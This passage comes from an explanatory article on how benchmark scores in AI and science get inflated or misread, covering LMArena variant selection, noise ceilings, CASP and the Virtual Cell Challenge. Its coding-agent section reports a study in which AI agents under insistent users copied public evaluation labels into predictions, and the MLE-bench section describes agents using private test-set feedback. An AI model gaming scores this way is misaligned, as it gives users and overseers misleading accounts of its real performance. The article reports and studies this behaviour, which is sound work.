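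To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap between the copies is ordinary noise, but a developer who publishes only the better score benefits from it. If 27 equally good variants each had a margin of this size, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

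The paper also reports simulations, but its figures conflict, with 10 variants adding about 100 points in one place and 20 variants adding about 50 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers follow from a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. This is compatible with the 21 points above, because more votes mean less noise to select from.

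Singh and colleagues also argue that developers who enter more models collect more of the visitors' questions and can train on them. In their experiment, a model trained mostly on these questions won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, against 23.5% for a model trained without them. LMArena replies that this test uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

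Picking the best of 27 variants is also a sensible way to build a product, if the developer releases the variant it tested. The problem is using the same votes to choose the model and to report its score. LMArena (2025) published a policy in May that allows any developer to test several variants. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, the score remains "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes.

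### Coding agents under pressure

An agent that can see the labels has a more direct route to a high score. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied a common way of working with coding agents, in which the user checks a score after each round and asks for a better one. They adapted 34 prediction tasks, mostly from Kaggle, covering tables, text and images. The agent's workspace for each task contained training data and a public evaluation set with its labels, while the researchers kept a private set hidden. A simulated user asked for improvements for up to 30 rounds. They ran 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek three times on each task, for a total of 1,326 runs.

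The researchers counted a run as exploitative if, in at least one round, the agent used the public labels as a shortcut, usually by copying them into its predictions or training on them. One language model screened every round, and a stronger one checked the flagged rounds. The stronger model agreed with human judges on 197 of 214 sampled rounds. It missed 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly flagged two, so the reported rate is probably a little low.

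The study found exploitation in 403 runs, or 30%, across all 34 tasks and 12 of the 13 models. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates for each model family fit 403.) The rate was 61% for OpenAI's models, 27% for Anthropic's, and close to zero for the others. Models that did better on the private data tended to exploit more often, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings after five rounds.

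The public score then stopped reflecting performance on the private labels. In a preliminary test on census data, all ten runs reached 100% on the public labels, while average accuracy on the private ones stayed near 81%. One run on recognising historical Japanese characters had a perfect public score and a private score of zero.

The researchers varied the user's messages in smaller experiments with four models and three tasks, with only 12 runs per setting. The first exploitative round came after about 20 rounds on average when the messages were mild, 4 when they were insistent and 12 when they were abusive. A plain instruction not to use the public labels cut the number of exploitative runs from 12 to 1.

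Contest organisers can prevent this behaviour by keeping the labels away from the agent. The 30% therefore does not estimate overfitting on hidden labels, and it applies only to cases where the user was insistent and had not prohibited the shortcut. But a developer's report of an agent's score is weak evidence if the agent could access the labels.

### The dispute over MLE-bench

OpenAI's MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests. *MLE-bench* (2024) explains that it grades agents against the private leaderboards because Kaggle submissions sometimes overfitted the public ones. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one in the original contest, and MLE-bench's own leaderboard ranks agents by the share of contests in which they earn medals. But teams run the agents and the grading software themselves, so the private labels stay hidden only if each team keeps them out of its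 agent's search.

In 2026 this led to a dispute in the project's GitHub repository. The maintainers had moved two entries to a separate list because their agents had used feedback from the test set. A participant then read the published code and reports of the other entries and argued that at least two more agents on the main leaderboard did the same. The participant said that one agent's code graded each candidate on the private test set and used the result to choose which candidates to develop further, though the team behind it had said they used only their own validation set. The other agent's developers had disclosed in their paper that it stopped as soon as the grader reported a medal.

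Even a yes-or-no signal can help a lot if the agent is allowed to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of crossing the medal line, an agent with 20 attempts would cross it at least once 88% of the time. An agent's real attempts resemble each other, so the true gain is smaller, and nobody in the dispute measured it.

The critic also listed differences between entries unrelated to test labels. Running times ranged from 12 to 36 hours, and the fastest hardware had up to seven times the computing power of the slowest. Some agents searched the web for winning solutions during the run, and others came with prepared notes on which models to use. Because the contests are old and their solutions public, agents with web access can find solutions instead of devising them. Only 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard had published complete code. The critic objected that the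 maintainers penalised teams for disclosing their methods while assuming that those who stayed silent had complied, and proposed a single leaderboard with columns for feedback, hardware and outside knowledge. These are one participant's findings, but the underlying weakness is clear from the benchmark's design.

### When to expect large overfitting

How much overfitting can raise a score depends on the number of labels. The table shows how much 100 scored attempts can add for a team that picks the best of 100 independent models, each with a true accuracy of 65%, and for a guesser who takes a majority vote.

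| Labels | Gain from picking the best | Gain from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points | 29 points |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 1 point |

Sample size should be counted in independent cases, so 4,000 recordings from seven people count for far fewer than 4,000. Chaibub Neto and colleagues showed that even the Ladder fails against a determined attacker when there are only a few dozen labels.

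If a test has fewer than about 1,000 independent labels and a developer reports the best of dozens of scored attempts, the score is probably inflated by several points. The inflation can be larger if each score guided the next attempt, if the attempts differed widely, or if the developer combined them by score. If an agent or its developer could read the labels or run the grader freely, the score may have no relation to skill, whatever the size of the test. The Kaggle record suggests an error of about a point or less when a test has 10,000 or more labels, someone other than the developer holds them, and submissions are limited. Even that error matters when the claimed lead is a fraction of a point, as it was for Baidu.

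## What should a score be compared with?

Suppose a solubility model scores 70% in a single submission on molecules it has never seen. Whether that is a good result depends on how much luck could have changed the score, what a simple method would score, how accurate the labels are and how well a chemist would do.

### Chance

The standard error of a score is the typical amount by which it would vary if the organiser drew a new test set of the same size from the same source. For a method that gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, it is

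$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. This formula gives the three-point margin for 1,000 molecules.

Some scientific tests are far smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, in which a model receives the context of a biology experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared them publicly. Turner (2026) quotes these details in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

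Suppose a model's estimates fall on the right side of 50% for 15 of the 21 hypotheses, or 71%. The standard error is 10 percentage points. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than doubling the standard error, gives a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 86%. Coin tosses would get 15 or more right 3.9% of the time and 14 or more right 9.5% of the time, so 15 is the lowest count that beats chance at the usual 5% level. A model with a true accuracy of 65% would get 15 or more right in only 36% of such tests.

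Scoring the probabilities with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, doesn't help much. A forecaster who always says either 70% or 30% and is right 70% of the time gets 0.09 for each right answer and 0.49 for each wrong one, which averages 0.21. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster is better by 0.04. Over 21 hypotheses the standard error is also 0.04, and in about one test in seven the forecaster would score worse than someone who always answered 50%. The lead would match the 95% margin of error only after about 80 results.

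The right comparison may be a model that always gives the more common answer, rather than a coin flip. If the experiments supported 15 of the 21 hypotheses, a model that answered "supported" every time would also get 71%.

All these figures treat the 21 results as independent. But seven academics supplied them, three each on average, and a model that knows one academic's field well will probably do well on all of that person's hypotheses. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of items,

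$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two items from the same group. The table applies it to a model with 70% accuracy and three hypotheses per academic.

| Correlation within a group | Effective number of results | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | ±20 points |
| 0.2 | 15 | ±23 points |
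| 0.5 | 10.5 | ±28 points |
| 1 | 7 | ±34 points |

Running the model many times on each hypothesis would average out the randomness in its answers, but there would still be only 21 results. Bio-Probe could reveal a model that is nearly always right, but it is too small to measure an ordinary improvement from one model to the next.

Comparing two methods takes fewer items if both answer the same ones, because the hard items are hard for both and largely cancel out. Only items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share *d* of the test and the scores differ by Δ, the standard error of the difference is

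$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a benchmark of problems in analysing genetic data, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% at its highest reasoning level and 31.5% with "Pro mode" on. If each mode had answered a different set of questions, each set would need about 2,060 questions for the 2.8-point gap to exceed the 95% margin of error. If both modes answered the same questions and their results differed on 10% of them, about 490 would be enough. OpenAI plans to give an outside tester a 50-question subset, on which a single pass rate near 30% would have a margin of about 13 points either way.

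Many scores have no simple formula for their standard error. Researchers often use the bootstrap for these:

1. Draw *n* items at random from the *n* test items, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Score both methods on this new set and note the difference.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

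If the range excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of items. When items come in groups, such as all the hypotheses from one academic, step 1 should draw whole groups. With only six or seven groups, the range tends to be too narrow, because so few groups can't represent the variety of the whole field. The bootstrap also can't correct for leakage, because it reuses the same test items and their labels.

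### A simple method

A model can beat chance by a wide margin and still do no better than a method that takes five minutes to write. The best-documented recent case comes from cell biology. To find out what a gene does, biologists turn it up or down in living cells, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Human cells have about 20,000 genes, so testing every pair of genes is impossible, and several groups have trained large neural networks to predict the results instead. Some of these networks are single-cell foundation models, which are first trained on measurements of millions of individual cells.

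Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. Their main dataset came from earlier experiments that raised the activity of 100 genes individually, and of 124 pairs of genes together, in a line of human leukaemia cells. They trained the models on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then scored predictions for the other 62 pairs on the 1,000 most active genes. They repeated this with five random splits.

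The models were compared with two baselines that used no data on gene pairs. One predicted no change. The other added the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale, so if raising gene A doubles the activity of gene X and raising gene B triples it, this baseline predicts a sixfold increase when both are raised. All seven models had larger errors than the additive baseline.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, which are joint effects that differ from the sum of the separate ones. Interactions are the main reason to test pairs. But they occurred in only about 5,000 of the 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, so predicting them reduced a model's average error very little, while getting the ordinary effects slightly wrong increased it a lot. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored the models on finding interactions, none did better than the baseline that predicted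 no change.

They also tested predictions for single genes that the models had not encountered in training, using three datasets from two human cell lines. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response of the training genes. The best predictor was a linear model that used perturbation results from the other cell line. Three of the foundation models were not designed for this task, so the researchers had to add a simple output layer to them. That may have hurt those three models' results, but it doesn't explain the results of the models that were designed for the task.

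Most replies have concerned the metric. Researchers at Shift Bioscience argue that deep models outperform the baselines on other measures. The systems biologist Julio Saez-Rodriguez, interviewed in *Benchmarking* (Allueva y Álava, 2026), cites both findings as an example of how conclusions depend on the evaluation protocol. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) similarly concludes that the dispute is now more about the design of the test than the design of the models. Both findings can be true, because a model may have a higher average error than simple addition but be better at telling one perturbation from another. Which measure matters depends on how a biologist wants to use the prediction.

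### How the metric changes the ranking

The Virtual Cell Challenge shows how strongly the choice of metric can influence a contest. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, first ran it in 2025, inspired by CASP. Contestants had to predict what happens in human embryonic stem cells when researchers turn down one gene, a change called a knockdown. According to BiopharmaTrend's *Arc Institute Launches Virtual Cell Challenge*, the organisers released results for 150 knockdowns as training data, used 50 others for the live leaderboard and kept 100 for the final ranking. With about 18,000 genes measured per knockdown, the final test covered almost two million values, but by the reasoning above it had at most about 100 independent cases.

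The score combined three metrics:

- The differential expression score (DES) measures how well a model identifies the genes whose activity really changed.
- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether the prediction for a knockdown is closer to that knockdown's true effect than to the effects of the others. A perfect score is 1, and a model that can't tell knockdowns apart gets about 0.5.
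- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the predicted and measured activity of each gene.

The organisers rescaled each metric so that the baseline, the average response in the training data, scored 0 and a perfect prediction scored 1, and then averaged the three. A result worse than the baseline also scored 0. The table gives the baseline values reported by one contestant, lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, and an entry described by another, Chu, in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*.

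| Entry | DES | PDS | MAE (lower is better) | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response | 0.106 | 0.514 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Chu's entry | 0.239 | 0.519 | 0.157 | 5.3 |

Chu's entry covered 14.9% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect DES and 1.0% for PDS. Its MAE was nearly six times the baseline's, so it scored 0 on that metric. Its overall score, the average of the three, was 5.3. If the organisers had allowed negative values, it would have been about −155. Another of Chu's entries had a lower DES but scored 5.8 overall.

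Once a contestant's MAE was worse than the baseline, worsening it further did not lower the score, so contestants had little reason to care about it. Improving on the baseline was also very hard. Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, explains that MAE favours cautious methods, which predict large changes only in genes that respond to many perturbations, as the average response does. Another blogger, gmdbioinformatics, in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, adds that averaging over 18,000 genes introduces a lot of random noise from barely active genes. According to lcmchris, PDS decided the ranking almost alone.

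PDS does not depend on the size of the errors. Suppose that knockdowns A and B both lower gene 1 by 1.0, while A raises gene 2 by 0.2 and B lowers it by 0.2. One model predicts a fall of 1.0 in gene 1 and no change in gene 2 for both knockdowns. Its average error is only 0.1, but its predictions are the same for A and B. A second model predicts a fall of 3 in gene 1 for both, with a rise of 2 in gene 2 for A and a fall of 2 for B. Its average error is 1.9, 19 times as large, but it gets a perfect PDS because each prediction is closer to the right knockdown's true effect than to the other's. For A, the total distances are 3.8 and 4.2. Chu wrote that the top methods weren't designed to get the size of the effects right, because neither PDS nor DES required it, though the winners drew on real biology to build their models.

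Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that MAE stopped influencing the leaderboard during the contest, because entries were not penalised for scoring worse than the mean. The organisers thought it would be unfair to change the scoring drastically halfway through, so they added a second award, the Generalist Prize. It used the original three metrics and four others, including the correlation between predicted and measured changes.

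The new metrics produced a different order. A team from the company Turbine used a simple regression model, which Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) traces back to 1970 and reports came 15th overall. The same team came third on the generalist leaderboard, according to Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026). The broader metrics did not simply favour old methods, since the biotech company Altos Labs won the Generalist Prize with a neural network trained on more than seven million cells.

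Adding metrics also adds loopholes. Turbine found that one of the four new metrics gave unexpectedly high scores to entries that predicted a single averaged profile per knockdown instead of individual cells. The team that came 14th, with a small model that trained in minutes, thought the field still lacked robust and biologically meaningful metrics (pablormier, *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*). Philipp Schäfer, a member of that team, later co-wrote a perspective on the subject, *Benchmarking biomedical foundation models* (2026), with Saez-Rodriguez and two researchers at New York University.

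Saez-Rodriguez told Allueva y Álava that the choice of metric should depend on the intended use. A biologist looking for a knockdown that would push a diseased cell towards a healthy state needs a model that can tell knockdowns apart, and can tolerate errors in effect size. A toxicologist who wants to know how strongly a treatment disturbs a cell needs accurate effect sizes. The group has published a classification of metrics, with software for comparing them, to help researchers choose. A pass-or-fail metric can also make smooth improvement over time look sudden.

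Which model wins can depend on the metric, so it matters who chooses the metric and when. Saez-Rodriguez recommends that developers build their methods without access to the final test data, and that someone else run the final evaluation. A developer who also defines the test and judges the result could compute a dozen metrics and report the one on which its model beats the baseline. This is another form of the selection effect, and fixing the metric and the baselines before seeing any results prevents it.

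### Simple methods after the 2026 contest

The organisers made the second contest harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), they released no training set. Contestants had to use the cells' undisturbed state and a list of genes to turn down to predict the effects of knockdowns in six cell lines that their models had never seen perturbed. The sequencing company Illumina won in November 2026 with a score of 0.4399. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large collection of cell measurements, for its win.

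If the leading teams looked up how other cells had responded to the same knockdowns, the result fits what Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found in 2025, when a linear model did best with perturbation data from another cell line, and suggests that progress in this field currently depends more on measurements than on the type of model. In that case the average response is too weak a baseline, because a contestant can copy the measured response of the most similar cell line. A neural network that predicts no better than this copy has added nothing to the data.

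Looking up old experiments is legitimate if biologists would have the same data in real use, but it would be leakage if a team used its own measurements of the test cell lines. The result is weaker evidence about cells in general than the number of knockdowns suggests, because the test has only six independent cases for judging whether a model works in unfamiliar cells.

### The noise ceiling

Laboratory measurements contain errors, so even a model that predicted every true value would not match every label. Its score would be the noise ceiling, the highest score that errors in the labels allow. Researchers estimate it by measuring some items again.

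Suppose the organiser of the solubility contest measured each test molecule once, then measured 200 of them again. The differences between the two values have a standard deviation of 0.5 logarithmic units. Both measurements contribute to the difference, so the error of a single measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5/√2, or 0.35. A perfect model predicts the true solubility, and the contest counts that prediction as correct if the first measurement is within 0.5 units of it. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens 84% of the time, so the ceiling on the score is 84%.

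Agreement between repeats is lower than the ceiling. Used as predictions, the second measurements would fall within 0.5 units of the first only 68% of the time, because both contain errors. A model that scores 70% therefore agrees with the labels slightly better than a second measurement does, but is still 14 points below the ceiling. The same applies to correlations. If two sets of repeats have a correlation of *r*, a perfect model would have a correlation of √*r* with either set, so repeats that correlate at 0.81 allow a model to reach 0.90.

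The ceiling changes how large a gain looks. In the solubility example, the older method had a real skill of 61% and the new one 65%. This four-point gain covers about a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. The organiser can also raise the ceiling by taking more measurements. Averaging two per molecule cuts the error to 0.25 units and raises the ceiling to 95%.

A score above the ceiling is a warning sign of leakage. As in the digit test for recall, knowledge of chemistry can't predict the random error in a label, so a model that matches the labels too closely must have had information about those measurements. In the example, the new method got 95 of the 100 molecules in published papers right. A perfect model would do that well less than once in 1,000 tests, so the result points to leakage. But the method's overall score of 70% was far below the ceiling and would have raised no suspicion.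 A score below the ceiling is no evidence that a test is clean, and organisers should check the ceiling on groups of items as well as on the whole set.

A score above the ceiling can have causes other than leakage. With 200 repeats, the organiser knows the ceiling only to within about four points. If the repeats came from different laboratories, they also include differences in equipment and method, so a model trained on data from the laboratory that made the labels can learn that laboratory's habits and score above the ceiling those repeats imply. Before accusing anyone of leakage, the organiser should have the original laboratory repeat the measurements.

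Perturbation data are especially noisy. When the Arc Institute announced its first contest, the trade magazine GEN noted that the effects of perturbations often reproduce poorly in independent experiments. The 2025 scale gave a perfect match with the measured data a score of 1, but no model could reach 1 if a repeat of the experiment would fall well short of it. It is hard to tell whether Illumina's 0.4399 is close to the limit without knowing what a repeat experiment would score on the same scale.

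### Human experts

Developers often compare a model with human experts, which readers tend to find the easiest comparison to understand. But a human score depends on who took part, how long they had, which tools they could use and what they stood to gain. In the RNA test behind OpenAI's best-of-ten result, people had two to three hours at most. The Virtual Cell Challenge gave people several months, offered a grand prize of $100,000 and drew more than 5,000 participants from 114 countries. The same biologist could do far better under the second arrangement, so "above the 90th percentile of experts" could mean that the model outscored experts who had only a few hours.

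A percentile among a few dozen people is also imprecise. If a model scores higher than a share *q* of the whole profession, the chance that it beats all *n* experts in a random sample is *qⁿ*. When a model does beat all *n*, setting *qⁿ* to 5% gives the lowest *q* still reasonably compatible with that result.

| Experts in the group, all beaten by the model | Lowest plausible percentile in the profession |
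|---|---|
| 10 | 74th |
| 20 | 86th |
| 57 | 95th |
| 300 | 99th |

So a model that beats all of 20 experts may still be worse than one in seven experts in the field. A model that beats 54 of 57, as in the RNA test, could be anywhere from the 86th to the 98th percentile. These ranges also assume that the participants are a random sample of the profession. In practice they are usually volunteers or contractors, and the best people in the field may be too busy to take part.

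Percentiles also don't show how large a difference in scores is. If the experts' correlations with the labels have a standard deviation of 0.02, an improvement of 0.026 takes a model from the 50th percentile to the 90th. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the same improvement takes it only to the 60th. A report should therefore give the experts' scores along with the percentile.

Experts may also differ from models in ways that average accuracy doesn't capture. *SciPredict* asked both to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models were about as accurate as the experts overall, but the experts were better at judging which questions they could answer. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they judged impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they judged feasible. The models were right only about 20% of the time even when they reported high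 confidence. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments by relying on the experts' predictions, but not the models'. The study tested models from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may judge their own answers better. Bio-Probe asks for a probability, so its results could be used to check this, although 21 are too few to do it well. The academics' own estimates, made before they ran their experiments, would be a natural human comparison.

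Another problem is that experts wrote the answers to some benchmarks. When the answer marked correct is what most experts believe, a model can beat individual experts by agreeing with the majority more often, but it gets no credit for being right when the majority is wrong. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* suggests that the field is running out of questions that expert consensus can settle, and proposes asking models to predict the results of unpublished experiments.

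## What do blind tests on new data add?

In a blind test, entrants make their predictions before the answers are published, so judges can rule out recall without knowing what a model trained on. The best-known example is CASP, a protein-structure prediction contest held every two years.

### One round of CASP

The contest uses the period in which a laboratory has the sequence of a protein but has not yet published its structure. CASP (2026) describes on its website how the latest round, CASP17, worked:

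1. Laboratories told the organisers about structures that they expected to publish soon.
2. From late April to the end of July, the organisers published the sequences. For proteins made of several chains, they at first withheld the number of copies of each chain, which biologists often don't know either. They added it in a second stage.
3. Entrants sent in predicted structures until the end of August, up to five per target, and marked one as their first choice. Automated servers typically had three days.
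4. The organisers compared every prediction with the measured structure.
5. Independent assessors, who could not compete in the category they judged, analysed and ranked the results.
6. Entrants had to publish a description of their method. Those who didn't could not give a talk at the conference or receive recognition from the assessors.

The organisers publish no scores until the season is over, so entrants can't tune their predictions to the test. The rule about first choices stops a group from getting credit for whichever of its five predictions turns out best. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, scored the 2024 round's predictions of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every contact between molecule and protein is right. The groups' first choices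 averaged 0.30, and the best of each group's five averaged 0.37.

A laboratory can exceed the limit of five by registering several groups to test several methods. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the top three groups on single proteins all came from the same laboratory.

### What CASP16 found

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, reports that 110 research groups sent in more than 128,000 predictions. After AlphaFold's jumps in 2018 and 2020, and a large gain on protein complexes in 2022, progress was slow.

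| Category | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 54 | Median match with experiment above 90 out of 100, almost unchanged since 2022 |
| Protein complexes | 40 | Median score for contacts between chains about 0.8 out of 1, slightly higher than in 2022 |
| RNA | 42 | Poor unless a related structure was already public; deep learning no better than older methods |
| Molecules with several shapes | 10 | Five partial successes, only one of them accurate for an unknown shape |
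| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | 229 | Much better than an older docking program, but often short of experimental accuracy |

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that prediction accuracy for single proteins has probably reached the noise ceiling, so a flat score there does not mean that the methods stopped improving. They are less sure about the small gain on complexes, because the 2024 targets may have been slightly easier.

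The scores for single proteins and complexes also use the best prediction from any group for each target. A biologist using one method would do worse, and could not know in advance which group to trust. In the drug-molecule category, the best prediction scored above 0.6 on 224 of the 229 targets, but the average group did so on fewer than one in five.

The drug-molecule category also shows how a careful blind test can go wrong. Two drug companies supplied almost all the data, and 189 of the 229 molecules bind to a single protein, autotaxin, so an average over all the molecules is mostly a score for autotaxin. On that average, the best entrant, ClusPro, scored 0.69, and Boltz-1, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, scored 0.53. If the four main proteins count equally, ClusPro scores 0.72 and Boltz-1 scores 0.70.

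Some of the labels were already public. In February 2025, the assessors learned that five of the 25 structures for a coronavirus protein had been in the public archive well before the deadline. They also found 18 of the 140 binding strengths in patents and papers. They removed all of these from the results, and the ranking on binding strength hardly changed.

AlphaFold 3 scored 0.80, higher than any entrant, but not under blind conditions. Its public version could handle only a small set of molecules during the contest, so Gilson and colleagues ran it afterwards, with almost no human input. Direct leakage is unlikely because its training data ended in September 2021, but the archive already held many structures of these proteins with other molecules. Gilson and colleagues found no link between AlphaFold 3's accuracy and the similarity of the closest known structure. AlphaFold 3 also placed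 a molecule almost perfectly on WDR55, a protein for which no similar complex was public. WDR55 is only one target, however, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another benchmark in which such methods did far worse on novel complexes.

Predicting how strongly the molecules bind went much worse. The best group's ranking had a Kendall correlation of about 0.4 with the measured ranking, so it put about 70% of pairs of molecules in the right order. Ranking the molecules by weight did almost as well.

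To estimate the noise ceiling, Gilson and colleagues assumed that a measurement is typically off by a factor of about three. They added random errors of that size to the data 1,000 times and compared each noisy copy with the original. They found that even a perfect predictor would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.73, which means putting roughly 86% of pairs in the right order. The ceiling was 0.54 for the protein chymase, because the 14 molecules tested against it differ less in binding strength. Results on those molecules could therefore barely distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

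### What has come out of CASP17

The organisers concluded that CASP16 pointed to a plateau, and chose categories for 2026 in which deep learning had yet to succeed, including antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, and proteins with few known relatives. A lower average score than in 2024 would therefore not mean that methods got worse. An undated tally on CASP's website (2026), apparently from the middle of the season, lists 269 registered groups (74 of them automated servers), 35 RNA targets and about 26,000 predictions.

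The organisers scheduled the results for the end of November, when the conference met in Rome. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their candidates.

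This information comes from the Tianjin centre, itself a winner, which gives its ranks but no scores. Ranks alone don't show whether predictions improved, because someone comes first even when nobody has improved. The assessors' papers take longer to appear. Gilson and colleagues published theirs in October 2025, more than a year after the last CASP16 deadline.

Each round has different targets, so measuring progress between rounds requires running the same method in each. In CASP16 the organisers included ColabFold, a server that runs AlphaFold 2. On single proteins it had the same median score as AlphaFold 3, but it did more than ten points worse on seven targets. Running the same version of the server on the 2026 targets would show how much of any change in scores comes from the targets.

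### Predicting which studies replicate

The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that promotes reproducible research, runs the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams receive published claims and estimate the probability that each will hold up when researchers repeat the study on new data. The organisers grade the estimates with the Brier score, so a team that always answered 50% would get 0.25.

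| Round | Teams | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 |

The Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + r(1-r)$$

Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the claims replicated. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from those that don't. The last part depends only on the overall replication rate *r*. It was almost exactly 0.25 in both rounds, so the task did not become easier in that sense.

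In round 1, about half of the claims replicated at every level of confidence. The forecasts barely distinguished claims that replicated from those that didn't, and any departure from 50% only added calibration error. In round 2, the replication rate rose with the teams' confidence, though the highest forecasts were still too high and the lowest too low.

All eight teams that took part in both rounds crossed the 0.25 line, so the improvement did not come only from new entrants. Between the rounds, the organisers released the outcomes of the first 132 claims for training, which may explain much of the improvement. The published analysis also uses each team's best-performing model, which adds some selection effect.

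The organisers' goal is a score consistently below 0.20. A forecaster who gives every claim a 72% or 28% chance of being true, and is right 72% of the time, scores about 0.20. The organisers planned a third round from April 2026 with only 40 to 55 claims. With 50 claims, chance alone could move that forecaster's score between about 0.15 and 0.26, so one round of this size can't show whether a team has reached the goal.

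### Drug properties

OpenADMET, an open-science project, measures how the body handles drug molecules. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. By July 2026 the project had made nearly 150,000 measurements on more than 30,000 compounds and run three blind challenges, according to Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *OpenADMET update* (2026). The first, on antiviral drugs, covered five properties and had 39 submissions on its final leaderboard, according to Polaris' *Unblinded Dataset for the ADMET challenge*. The second, the ExpansionRx contest, used held-out molecules for its final ranking. The third attracted more than 350 groups.

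The latest challenge concerns PXR, a protein that can cause harmful interactions between drugs when a molecule activates it. OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* describes two tracks, one for predicting how strongly a molecule activates PXR and one for predicting how it binds. The project solved 184 new structures of molecules bound to PXR, roughly tripling the public total.

The organisers released the first-phase labels while the contest was still running. This imitates a drug project, in which chemists see each batch of results before they design the next, but only the later molecules still provide a blind test. *PXR Activity Prediction* (2026), a report by one team, VIDraft, describes adding the first-phase molecules to the team's training data. It also gives a rank correlation of 0.944 on a first-phase holdout, which is not a blind result because those labels were already public.

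### Findings published after a model's cutoff

A cheaper approach is to collect questions from papers that appeared after a model's training cutoff. *SciPredict* has 405 tasks from physics, biology and chemistry papers published online after March 31, 2025. Experts described each experiment and separated the set-up from the result. The model must predict the result by choosing an option, giving a number or writing an answer. A preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads the leaderboard with 25.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 23.1%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gets 14.7%. With 405 tasks, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the leading models are hard to tell apart.

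Most of the listed models date from 2025, and the test is weaker for newer ones. Claude Opus 4.7 has a January 2026 cutoff, so it may have trained on nine months of the papers that SciPredict draws on. A higher score from such a model could reflect recall rather than better prediction.

*The Singularity Gate* avoids this by using only findings published after the latest cutoff of any model it tests. It admits a finding only if it overturned a prevailing view, could in principle have been worked out from earlier knowledge, and had not appeared in a preprint, talk or thesis. The models have no web search. Graders give each response 0 to 5 points for its reasoning *R* and 0 to 5 for its outcome *O*, and the score is

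$$100 \cdot \frac{R \times O}{25}$$

A response with the right outcome (5) but poor reasoning (1) scores 20%, which limits credit for lucky guesses or recalled answers. Claude Opus 4.7 leads in four of six fields, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leads in physics and astronomy.

A model's training data can include a few documents from after its measured cutoff, but the choice of findings is a larger problem. Every answer overturns the prevailing view, so a model that always rejects that view has an advantage it would not have in a laboratory, where most surprising ideas turn out to be wrong. Another problem is that the people who decided a finding could have been worked out beforehand already knew the answer.

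### What each design rules out

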